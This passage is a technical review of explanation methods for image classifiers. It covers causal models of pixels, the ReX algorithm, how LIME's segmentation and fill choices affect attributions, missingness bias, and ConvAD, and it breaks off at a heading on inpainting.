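In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) build on the lack of arrows between pixels. They argue that pixels are causally independent, and that this is an accurate description of images rather than a convenient approximation, because covering some pixels does not affect the others. They made their "Photobombing" test set by placing black patches over ordinary photographs, and they consider the results perfectly valid images. A real object in front of the subject would also leave the unobscured pixels unchanged. They accept that pixels are strongly correlated but attribute the correlation to the real world that produced the data.

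The argument for treating pixels as independent has grown stronger over the years. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) treats independence only as an assumption that makes the definitions easier. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) admit that the assumption might seem far-fetched, since a cat's eye usually appears near a cat's ear, but defend it by pointing out that hiding the ear does not change the pixels of the eye. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes the same assumption for brain scans.

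"Covering a pixel" can mean editing the file or changing something in the world. If it means editing the file, independence holds for every kind of data, including the loan form in Janzing and colleagues' argument, so images are no different from tables in this respect. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening state that independence does not hold for tabular or spectral data. For tables, this is correct only if the change happens in the world.

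The claim about spectra is harder to defend. A spectrum records the intensity of light, or of some other signal, at many wavelengths. One substance may produce several peaks that rise and fall together, but a filter that blocks one wavelength does not change the others. Spectra therefore belong with images, by the argument about the cat's ear. Chockler and colleagues now plan to apply their method to tables, time series and spectroscopy, because these suit reasoning by occlusion.

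"Covering a pixel" can also mean putting a real object in front of the camera. Independence then holds only approximately, because the object may cast a shadow and the camera may adjust its exposure. Other events, such as the cat turning its head or the lamp going out, change thousands of pixels at once. Even then, no pixel influences another, because the event changes the scene and the scene determines the pixels. Chockler and colleagues are therefore right that pixels do not generally influence each other, but their claim does not cover how the things in the picture influence each other.

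### A causal model of one photograph

Chockler and colleagues build a causal model for a single image $x$ and a single classifier $\mathcal{N}$. The variable $v_i$ for pixel $i$ is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking value has replaced it. The output variable $O$ records whether the classifier still gives the original label:

$$O = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{N}(v \odot x) = \mathcal{N}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

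Here $v \odot x$ is the image after masking the pixels marked 0. The graph has two layers, with an arrow from every pixel to $O$ and no arrows between pixels.

This avoids the problem of changing meanings, because $v_i$ always represents whether this pixel of this photograph is visible. The model needs no reference images or causal discovery. But because every arrow points to the output, the model describes only the program, and every effect in it is direct.

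An explanation in this model is a set of pixels that restores the original label when everything else is masked, and that contains no smaller set that also does so. The responsibility of a pixel is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if none does. Suppose an image has four pixels, and the classifier outputs "cat" exactly when pixel 1 is unmasked or pixels 2 and 3 both are. The explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. Pixel 1 has a responsibility of 1, pixels 2 and 3 have 1/2 each, and pixel 4 has 0.

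Independence between pixels makes the theory much simpler. In a general causal model, changing one variable may change others, and a definition of "cause" has to account for that. With independent pixels, testing for a cause only requires masking pixels and reading the label. Computing exact explanations is still infeasible, because a 224 × 224 image has $2^{50{,}176}$ sets of pixels. Chockler and colleagues prove that even deciding whether one given set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

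### How ReX finds a sufficient set

Their tool, ReX, approximates an explanation in these steps:

1. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles.
2. It shows the classifier each combination of rectangles with the others masked. There are 15 combinations, but one is the whole image, so 14 need testing.
3. It assigns responsibility to the rectangles by the rule above. If the label returns only when rectangles 0 and 2 are both visible, each of them gets 1/2.
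4. It cuts the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeats the tests. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one intact while it cuts the other, and then swaps them. By default it follows only the smallest successful combination. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
5. It does all this for 20 random starting cuts, spreads each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels, and averages the results into a map.
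6. It starts from a fully masked image and reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

The final set is sufficient, since the classifier has just confirmed it, but it may contain a few more pixels than necessary. The random cuts in step 5 matter because a single cut can be misleading. If the object sits in the exact centre, all four rectangles may be equally necessary, so the first round does not distinguish between them.

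One example is a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. The map is crude after one starting cut. After many, it peaks on both sides of the person and is highest around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone is enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on three classifiers. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and ViT is a transformer, which processes it as a sequence of patches. The average size of an explanation, as a share of the image, was as follows on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection:

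| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

Kernel SHAP is the version of SHAP that uses LIME's regression. Across the four test collections, ReX's explanations covered an average of about 3% to 5% of the image on the two convolutional networks, but 14% to 22% on ViT. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including the last step.

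These results show that ReX is good at finding small sufficient sets, which is what its designers built it to do. The other tools only rank pixels, so Chockler and colleagues ran ReX's final step on those rankings too. ReX's advantage cannot come from causal links between pixels, because its causal model contains none. It more likely comes from the search, which keeps subdividing the regions the classifier responds to, while LIME keeps the segments it starts with.

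On the Photobombing images with ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the black patches. Kernel SHAP scored 92% even though its explanations covered about two thirds of the image, so the patches must be small and a high score is easy to achieve.

### What a sufficient set reveals about a classifier

A photograph usually has several sufficient sets. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening looked for non-overlapping sets and, with ResNet50, found at least two in about nine out of ten ImageNet photographs. When they required each set to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, about half of the photographs had only one. In a picture that the classifier labelled "racket", two of the sets included parts of the racket, and a third was part of the player's shorts. The shorts gave slightly higher confidence than either piece of racket. This is useful to anyone checking the classifier,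 and a single explanation could easily have left out the shorts.

Adding pixels to a sufficient set can also change the label. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, took a set of pixels that was sufficient for "ladybug" and added 10 or 20 more from the same photograph (they give both figures). The label changed to "eft", a young newt, although the classifier labels the whole photograph "ladybug". In another image, the sufficient set gave "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the full image. Sets that were also necessary for the label, and that matched the original confidence, covered about 53% of the image on average. So even if 4% of an image is sufficient for a label, the classifier may still have used some of the other 96%.

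The sets depend heavily on the model. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 classifiers with the same photographs in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. The average set size ranged from 5% to 25% of the image. The best models of five different designs had pairwise overlap scores between 0.14 and 0.30, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared pixels. Since the photographs were the same, these differences come from the classifiers and from how they handle masked images.

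Masking is itself a concern because, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, virtually every image ReX creates is off-distribution. They suggest that the size of a set may partly measure how well a model copes with such images. Assuming that pixels are independent does not rule out such images, because a graph with no arrows between pixels permits any masking.

### The coupled pixels

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) are less confident about independence. They define variables as causally independent if setting any of them never changes the values of the others. They then describe a case where the variables are not independent, adapted from a well-known puzzle in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive breaks it.

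Two pixels each have a power switch. When the first pixel lights up, it turns the second one off, even if the second has power. The classifier answers "active" if either pixel is lit. Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the switches and $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the pixels:

$$L_1 = P_1, \qquad L_2 = P_2 \wedge \neg L_1, \qquad \text{active} = L_1 \vee L_2$$

With both switches on, the first pixel is lit and the second is dark. What happens when someone turns off the first switch depends on whether the second pixel may respond:

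| Situation | First pixel | Second pixel | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | lit | dark | active |
| First switch off, second pixel responds | dark | lit | active |
| First switch off, second pixel held dark | dark | dark | inactive |

The first pixel produced the label, although the second row suggests that the first switch made no difference, since the label is the same without it. Halpern's definition of a cause handles this by allowing us to hold some variables at their actual values. If we keep the second pixel dark, as it was, turning off the first switch changes the label, so the switch counts as a cause. In the terms used for tables, the first switch has a direct effect on the label but no total effect.

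A masking tool such as ReX always produces the third row. It edits the file to blacken the first pixel, the second remains dark, and the label changes. The tool reports the first pixel, which is also the answer under Halpern's full definition. The tool's answer is therefore not wrong in this example, but masking tools cannot detect that the second pixel is a backup, which matters to someone who wants to know what would happen if the first pixel failed.

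Chockler and Halpern conclude that the pixels of an image may well be causally connected, that current methods do not seem to handle these connections, and that good explanations will need to take them into account. The 2026 paper, on which Chockler is first author, cites their paper for a fuller discussion of independence but does not address this warning.

For ordinary photographs, the warning applies only weakly to pixels. On certain sensors, an overexposed spot spills charge into its neighbours, and most cameras work out part of the colour at each pixel from the pixels around it. These effects are mostly short-range and finished before the classifier receives the picture. The clearest exception is pictures from image generators that draw one pixel at a time, where the earlier pixels influence each new one.

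The example fits photographs much better if the variables are objects. Suppose a large dog stands in front of a small one and hides it completely. The small dog is visible only if it is there and the large dog is not, which is the equation for $L_2$. The classifier outputs "dog". If a tool masks the large dog, no dog is in view, so the label changes and the tool attributes the original label to that region. But if the large dog had walked away before the photograph was taken, the small one would have been visible and the label would still have been "dog". No analysis of the pixels can reveal this, because the small dog does not appear in the photograph.

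Chockler and Halpern are right that causal structure matters, but in most photographs it connects the things in the scene rather than the pixels. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes a graph over a few latent variables that generate the pixels, and *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) defines its graph over named states from which an image is rendered.

### Thousands of variables with a known graph

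Pixels are hard to use as variables in a causal graph because there are so many of them and no graph is available. Work on genes helps separate these two obstacles. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains models with thousands of inputs, but it requires the graph in advance.

Their method extends integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. The method needs the model's gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each input), so it does not treat the model as a black box. In the causal version, each feature equals a prediction from its direct causes plus a remainder. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along the path, which takes feature $i$ from its baseline value $b_i$ to its real value $x_i$. Write $h_i$ for the remainder of feature $i$, $F_i$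 for the rate at which the output changes with feature $i$, and $s_{ji}$ for the rate at which the prediction of feature $j$ changes with feature $i$. The score is then

$$R_i = \int_0^1 F_i(t)\,h_i'(t)\,dt \;+\; (x_i - b_i)\sum_j \int_0^1 F_j(t)\,s_{ji}(t)\,dt$$

where $h_i'$ is the rate at which the remainder changes along the path, and the sum runs over the features that $i$ directly influences. The first term is the direct effect, from the part of the feature that its causes do not predict. The second is the indirect effect through other features.

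The applicant has 12 years of schooling and an income of 800, and the baseline is the average applicant, with 14 years and 1,000. The model's output is the applicant's income. Ordinary integrated gradients attribute the full −200 difference to income. The causal version attributes −100 to schooling, because the applicant has two fewer years than the baseline and each year predicts 50 in income. It attributes the remaining −100, which schooling does not predict, to income. Asymmetric Shapley values gave the same split.

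On synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features, Michiels and colleagues compared their method's ranking of features with the true causal effects. The match was almost perfect for root features. Causal Shapley values came close but took hours, while the new method took minutes. Both methods received the true causal equations, so the experiment tested computation, not causal discovery. Michiels and colleagues also used data with 2,320 to 6,941 genes, whereas Heskes and colleagues had tested causal Shapley values on seven features. In the worst case, computation grows with the square of the number of features, so an image with 50,176 positions would need about 52 times as much computation as 6,941 genes, which is demanding but may be feasible.

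The number of variables is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of a causal graph, which the gene data have and photographs don't. A gene is the same gene in every cell, and biologists can switch one off and measure how the others respond. Michiels and colleagues took the arrows for their real data from OmniPath, a curated database of such relationships. No similar database could exist for pixel positions, because there is no fact about whether the pixel at row 60, column 90 influences the one at column 91.

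The method would still run on an invented graph, but its reported tolerance for errors in the graph would probably not help. Michiels and colleagues found that removing or reversing arrows reduced performance, while adding false arrows did almost no harm, probably because a false arrow between unrelated genes predicts nothing and gets almost no weight. Adjacent pixels, however, predict each other very well. Drawing an arrow from every pixel to its right-hand neighbour would move most of the credit for each pixel to the pixel on its left, and further left in the version of the method that follows longer chains. Reversing all the arrows would move the credit to the right, even though the photograph and classifier were the same.

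## Image segments as variables

Explainers for images usually treat each superpixel, or segment, as one variable, rather than each pixel. A photograph then has perhaps 60 variables instead of 50,176, and some of them may cover something recognisable, such as an ear. This makes the number of variables manageable, but it does not supply the causal graph that pixels lacked.

### From an image to a row of switches

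*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how LIME builds the neighbourhood of an image by default. LIME divides the image into segments and makes 1,000 copies. In each copy, it independently keeps each segment or replaces it with that segment's average colour, with equal probability, and records the results as a row $z$ of ones (kept) and zeros (replaced). It then fits the weighted regression as it does for tables and highlights the segments with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

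The surrogate's inputs record only which segments are visible, not their colours. Each coefficient therefore estimates how much the output rises when a given segment of this photograph is visible instead of replaced.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compare four algorithms for cutting up the image:

- **Quickshift** places each pixel in a space with three dimensions for colour and two for position, then moves it towards nearby points where pixels are denser, so that each dense cluster becomes a segment.
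- **SLIC** starts from a regular grid of centres, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats.
- **Felzenszwalb's algorithm** links neighbouring pixels and merges regions when the difference between them is small compared with the differences inside them.
- **Watershed** treats the picture as a landscape in which sharp changes of brightness are ridges, and floods it from chosen starting points until the pools meet.

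Quickshift was LIME's default in 2019, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) still lists it as the default.

### How close is a copy to the original?

LIME measures closeness from the switches alone. If a share $t$ of the segments is off, the copy has the weight

$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

With the default width, $\nu = 0.25$, a copy's weight is 0.87 when a quarter of its segments are off, 0.50 at half and 0.14 at three quarters. But the coin tosses largely determine which copies exist. With 60 segments, the average in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, a copy almost always has between 20 and 40 off, and practically never as few as six. LIME's neighbourhood therefore consists of photographs that are about half covered, and weighting them cannot make up for the lack of copies closer to the original.

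Counting switches treats all segments alike, so covering a blank piece of sky moves a copy as far from the original as covering a face. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the distance between the pixels of the two images instead, an approach that *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) also describes. Suppose one segment has 100 pixels whose brightness changes by 0.5, and another has 400 pixels whose brightness changes by 0.1. The distances are $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5$ and $\sqrt{400 \times 0.01} = 2$, so the copy with the larger covered area is closer to the original. This measure depends on both the segment and the replacement colour.

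In a table, an income of 900 is closer to 800 than an income of 2,000 is, and the same formula can measure the distance between any two applicants. A segment's switch is either on or off, and switch settings can be compared only between a photograph and its own copies, because two photographs have different segments. Pixel distance can compare two photographs of the same size, but it is sensitive to alignment. If the camera moves slightly in front of a striped fence, a large share of the pixels may change although the scene has not.

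### Different borders, different scores

A simple case shows why the choice of segments matters. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a certain shape is completely visible and 0 otherwise, and the borders divide the shape among $p$ segments. If all copies have equal weight, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient of segment $j$ is

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)$$

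All $p$ segments are on with probability $1/2^p$, or $1/2^{p-1}$ given that segment $j$ is on. The coefficient is therefore $2(1/2^{p-1} - 1/2^p) = 1/2^{p-1}$. A shape inside one segment gives that segment a score of 1. If even a sliver of the shape crosses into a second segment, each of the two scores 1/2. If the borders divide the shape among four segments, each scores 1/8, for a total of only 1/2. Shapley values would be $1/p$ each, which keeps the total at 1, but they would still depend on the borders.

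Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared the influence of segmentation with that of the scoring formula. They tested more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. To measure explanation quality, they hid the least important pixels first, repeated the test with the most important first, and took the difference in the classifier's average confidence. Replacing a 7 × 7 grid with about 49 SLIC segments raised this difference by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points for each of four formulas, including those of LIME and SHAP. With the segments fixed, the four formulas differed by at most 1.2 points.

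Schallner and colleagues had found a much larger effect in a narrower test. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise malaria in images of blood cells and took 85 infected cells that it classified correctly. For each cell, they compared LIME's top segment with the area people had marked as most relevant, dividing the overlap by the combined area. The average score was 0.52 with default Quickshift, 0.86 with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with a compact version of Watershed. Tuning Quickshift raised its average to 0.89. However, they tuned the algorithms to maximise this same score, which rewards segments that fit the marked outline whether or not the classifier relies on exactly that area.

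*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces these colour-based algorithms with Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines the objects in a picture and their parts. Its method, DSEG-LIME, discards segments under 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a tree with parts below wholes, and gives LIME the top level. It assigns any gaps to the nearest segment. The user can then ask for a second round, which splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts.

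They tested the top level on 100 ImageNet images with the classifier EfficientNetB4, adjusting the other algorithms to produce a similar number of segments (about 21). Each explanation had at most three segments. For 20 of the images, 87 people rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Segments from | Label survives with only the explanation visible | Label changes with the explanation hidden | Average rating |
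|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 77 | 72 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 2.59 |

Segment Anything has a clear lead only when the explanation is hidden, probably because its segments cover whole objects. An algorithm that cuts a bus into five pieces may leave the rear tyre visible, and in the ReX example the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus". The high ratings are less informative about the classifier, because people may like whole objects regardless of what the classifier uses. Knab and colleagues accept that intuitive explanations may not match a model's logic.

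Dividing an image into objects is of little help with a scanned invoice. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes, and explained its outputs for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared colour-based segments with rectangular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. In the table below, "agreement" is the correlation between segment rankings from repeated runs. "Restoring" is the model's average confidence as segments reappear on a masked page, most important first, so higher is better. "Masking" is its average confidence as segments disappear in the same order, so lower is better.

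| Segments | Agreement | $R^2$ of surrogate | Restoring | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | .432 | .389 | .080 | .073 |
| SLIC | .792 | .218 | .374 | .089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | .975 | .508 | .589 | .126 |
| Text boxes only | .933 | .557 | .764 | .031 |
| Text boxes, background as one segment | .875 | .571 | .179 | .359 |

The plain grid, which ignores the text, gives the most stable rankings. Much of the stability must therefore come from having few segments, which fits Telnoff and colleagues' finding that agreement falls as the number of segments grows. The last two rows are also hard to fit into a simple ranking of methods. Making the background switchable cuts the restoring score from .764 to .179, probably because the background otherwise stays visible throughout the test and helps the classifier.

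Their strongest evidence concerns identification codes. Earlier research showed that many RVL-CDIP documents carry a code that reveals their class, and that classifiers exploit it. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 sampled documents. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15 and had an average rank of about 39 in the other 10. SLIC tends to merge the small code with the blank paper around it. An auditor using SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut in most of these 15 documents.

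### Why causal discovery has nothing to work on

Even with better borders, segments do not produce the table that CALIME's graph search needs, with many rows in which the same columns take different values. Segment 17 may be a dog's left ear in one photograph and a patch of lawn in the next, because the number reflects only the order in which the algorithm listed its segments. Ribeiro and colleagues met this problem when they wanted to pick a representative set of explanations. For text, they added up each word's importance across documents, but for images they would have needed features comparable across segments, such as colour histograms, and they left that to future work.

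If we used LIME's 1,000 perturbed copies as rows instead, a search would correctly find no arrows between the switches, because LIME set each one by an independent coin toss. We could also lay the outline of segment 17 over other photographs and record the average colour inside it. This would give us real observations, but the outline, like a pixel position, would have no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next.

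The values of segments are also a problem. Income can be 800, 900 or 2,000, and a regressor can learn how it rises with schooling. A segment is either "on", with its original content, or "off", with a replacement chosen by the analyst. There is no data on how segment 18 would have looked had segment 17 been different, so CALIME's regressors would have nothing to learn from.

Segment borders also depend on the picture. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) point out in *LIMEcraft* that superpixels ignore what the objects are, and that noise or a partly covered object can disrupt them. Their tool lets users draw segments by hand. If someone paints the dog's ear the colour of the lawn and runs the segmentation again, the ear may merge with the grass, so that changing the variable's value removes the variable. LIME avoids this by keeping the original borders for every altered copy of the photograph.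 That works for one photograph but does not define a variable that other photographs share.

### Part of, next to and cause of

A diagram of the relations between segments can look much like a causal graph. In DSEG-LIME's tree, a line may run from an airliner down to its wing. The line reflects overlap. The method divides the area that segments $s_1$ and $s_2$ share by the area of $s_2$, and a high value means that $s_2$ lies mostly inside $s_1$. The wing is part of the airliner, so it cannot also be an effect of the airliner, just as an ear cannot be an effect of its pixels.

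*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of image regions by starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging two adjacent regions until one region covers the image. It prefers merges that produce small, compact regions of uniform colour. Adjacency has no direction, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. A lamp on one side of a photograph may cast a shadow on the other, while a dog and the fence behind it share a long border but have no effect on each other. Even for the lamp and the shadow, the causal relation is between things in the room, not between regions of the image.

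These trees still affect the scores. ShapBPT uses Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players in groups. They average only over orders in which the members of a group enter one directly after another. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when at least two of three segments A, B and C are visible. The ordinary Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the tree groups A with B, four orders remain: ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. In each order, the second segment to enter changes the output to 1. That segment is always A or B, so A and B score 1/2 each and C scores 0. The classifier treats all three segments alike, so the difference comes entirely from the tree.

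Asymmetric Shapley values also restrict the orders, but they require causes to enter before effects. The two methods look similar in code, so it is easy to use a part-whole tree by mistake when a causal order is needed. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, propose a hierarchy of segments partly because causal graphs are rarely available for images. The hierarchy reduces computation and keeps the pieces of an object together, but it does not replace the missing graph because it contains no information about what would change if something in the scene were different.

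### Would named objects restore the columns?

An object detector, a model that finds and names the things in a picture, could turn each photograph into a table row with columns such as "dog", "ball" and "sofa". Whether a dog is present means the same thing in every row and varies across photographs, so a causal search could use it as a variable. Columns for size or position would be harder to define, because a photograph may contain two dogs or none. The table would also record the detector's mistakes as facts about the scene.

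The larger loss is that an object detector leaves out anything it has no label for. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever an image contained snow or a light background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible feature, and afterwards 25 did. A detector trained to recognize animals and furniture but not snow would have left the decisive column out of the table. It would probably also miss the identification code on an invoice, or report it only as "text". Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of segments can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and a list of objects could not explain it either.

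Segments can also recur across photographs without having names. In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) group pixels by the classifier's internal activations, so they no longer treat the classifier as a black box. Across all the training photographs of birds in one collection, a single group contained heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, but also a watermark. This group could serve as a column because it appears in many photographs. However, it roughly means "what this classifier processes as bird-like", which is informative about the classifier but is not a thing in the world that could cause another.

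The arrows could still be untrustworthy even if every object were listed and named correctly. In the wolf photographs, the columns "wolf" and "snow" would match perfectly because the researchers chose the pictures that way. CALIME's search assumes that the way rows were selected has not created such dependences. Ordinary photo collections can also break this assumption, though less visibly, because photographers choose what to include in the frame.

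## Replacing part of an image

A perturbation method for tables can always replace a cell's value with another valid one, but a segment of a photograph has no value that means "absent". Every pixel must have some colour, and any colour could belong to a real object, so switching a segment off means replacing it with something else in the black box's input.

### What different fills leave behind

The usual substitutes are black, a mean colour, a blurred copy of the original, random noise and content from a generative model. Black erases everything inside the segment but keeps its outline, so blacking out a bird leaves a bird-shaped patch. The segment's own mean colour, LIME's default, keeps both the outline and the average colour, so it hides nearly uniform objects poorly, such as a plain plaster on a finger. Blur also keeps coarse shapes. Noise destroys them but adds a texture that hardly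 any photograph contains. Generated content can blend in without a visible border, but it may show the same object again.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* compared four of these fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. In each photograph, a segmentation model outlined the bird, one of the fills replaced everything inside the outline, and a classifier predicted the species.

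| Bird region | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% |
| Blurred | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted (generated content) | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

A low figure does not prove that a fill has cleanly removed the bird. Noise has the lowest figure, but that may be because it confuses the classifier. Even 8.9% is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The classifier may be inferring the species from the surroundings, or the generative model may have drawn another bird.

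### Missingness bias

A fill can also push the classifier towards an answer unrelated to the photograph. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each into 196 square patches and recorded the output of a ResNet-50 as they blacked out more and more of them.

With half of the patches black, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These labels make some sense for a picture full of black squares, but they don't reflect what is still visible. A photograph of a flatworm was labelled a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The labels changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were largely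 unrelated to the original ones. Filling the patches with mean or random colours had similar effects. Blur caused less bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed.

This is a serious problem for LIME, which typically turns off about half of the segments in each copy. In the experiments with generated content, the classifier assigned about a fifth of LIME's grey copies to just three classes ("jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and a fungus called hen-of-the-woods). The classifier recognised a freight car in one photograph with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car reduced this to 0.39, while greying out background segments and leaving the car in view reduced it to 0.003. A surrogate fitted to such outputs would attribute much of the prediction to the background.

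Jain and colleagues tested how much LIME's explanations depend on the fill colour by running it with eight colours, from black to white. For the ResNet, the top-ranked patches overlapped between colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would. When they removed patches in the order LIME ranked them, the predicted label changed about as quickly as when they removed patches in random order, because the black squares left behind caused most of the change wherever they were.

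Retraining the ResNet on images with half of their patches blacked out largely removed the bias. However, the retrained network is a different model, so an explanation of it may not apply to the one already in use.

More recent work shows that the bias is not limited to convolutional networks or to everyday photographs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, the prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias as the shift in how often the model predicts each class:

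$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the same share for masked images. If a model classifies half of the intact scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.1 \log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 \log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.37. The bias is zero if masking does not change the shares.

Their remedy, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. It replaces the raw class scores $z$ for a masked image with $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the intact image. This often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. They also tested tables, and on two of them a model's built-in handling of missing cells increased the bias, so a designated "missing" value is not necessarily neutral either.

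A bias of zero is not always the right target. If a mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, yet the formula counts it as bias and MCal learns to reverse it. Covered tumours cannot fully explain the shift, because Sridhar and colleagues still found one when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked.

An earlier proposal, *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), gives unusual copies less influence. It trains a separate network to estimate how closely a perturbed image resembles the training data, from 0 for a copy no more typical than a completely grey image to 1 for one at least as typical as the original. It then multiplies the black box's output by this estimate before computing the scores. This reduces the effect of unusual copies, but if nearly all copies are unusual, little remains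 to learn from.

### Switching off part of the model

Another approach is to make the model skip the region instead of filling it. This is fairly simple in a vision transformer, which turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the missing patches and passed on the rest.

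When the tokens for missing patches were deleted, the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, as they were for intact photographs. It often kept its original label with large parts of the image missing, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related. The flatworm photograph, for example, was labelled either flatworm or sea slug. LIME's explanations no longer depended on a fill colour, because none was used, and removing the top-ranked patches changed the label much sooner than removing random ones. Blacking out patches biased the transformer more than deleting tokens did, but less than it biased the ResNet.

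A convolutional network's filters need a complete grid, so part of an image cannot be deleted the way tokens can. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) instead switch off the network's internal responses to the masked region. Their algorithm, ConvAD, passes the mask through the network along with the image. After each convolution, it calculates the share of each response's input positions that are unmasked. If that share is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, it sets the response to zero.

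Suppose a filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, three of which are visible. The visible share is 1/3, so the network keeps the response at $\tau = 0$ and switches it off at $\tau = 0.5$. Chanchal and colleagues used $\tau = 0$, which switches off only responses that depend entirely on masked positions. With nothing masked, the modified network gives the same outputs as the original.

They tested ConvAD on three convolutional networks, with 150 images from each of three collections, and looked for sufficient sets of pixels like those ReX finds. For a photograph of an ibex, four fixed fills each produced a set that the network still labelled "ibex", but only ConvAD's set contained any part of the animal. The team then pasted the sets onto 100 plain backgrounds of different colours. ConvAD's sets kept their label more often in most cases, and no single fill value was best across models and collections.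 This suggests that a set found with a black fill may depend partly on the black around it.

Pasting the sets onto photographs of other things was a harder test. Even ConvAD's sets, which had to retain 90% of the original confidence, kept their label only about 20% of the time.

Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of ConvAD. Filters that straddle the edge of the mask leak some information across it, the user needs access to the network's internals, and the current version works only for convolutional networks. Their claim that the method avoids off-distribution inputs is true of the visible pixels, but the later layers still receive patterns of zeros that probably never occurred in training. Zero is therefore a fill value inside the network, although apparently a less harmful one than black in the image.

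Deleting tokens and switching off responses both show what the model does with the remaining pixels, but not what the scene would have looked like without the object.

### Inpainting

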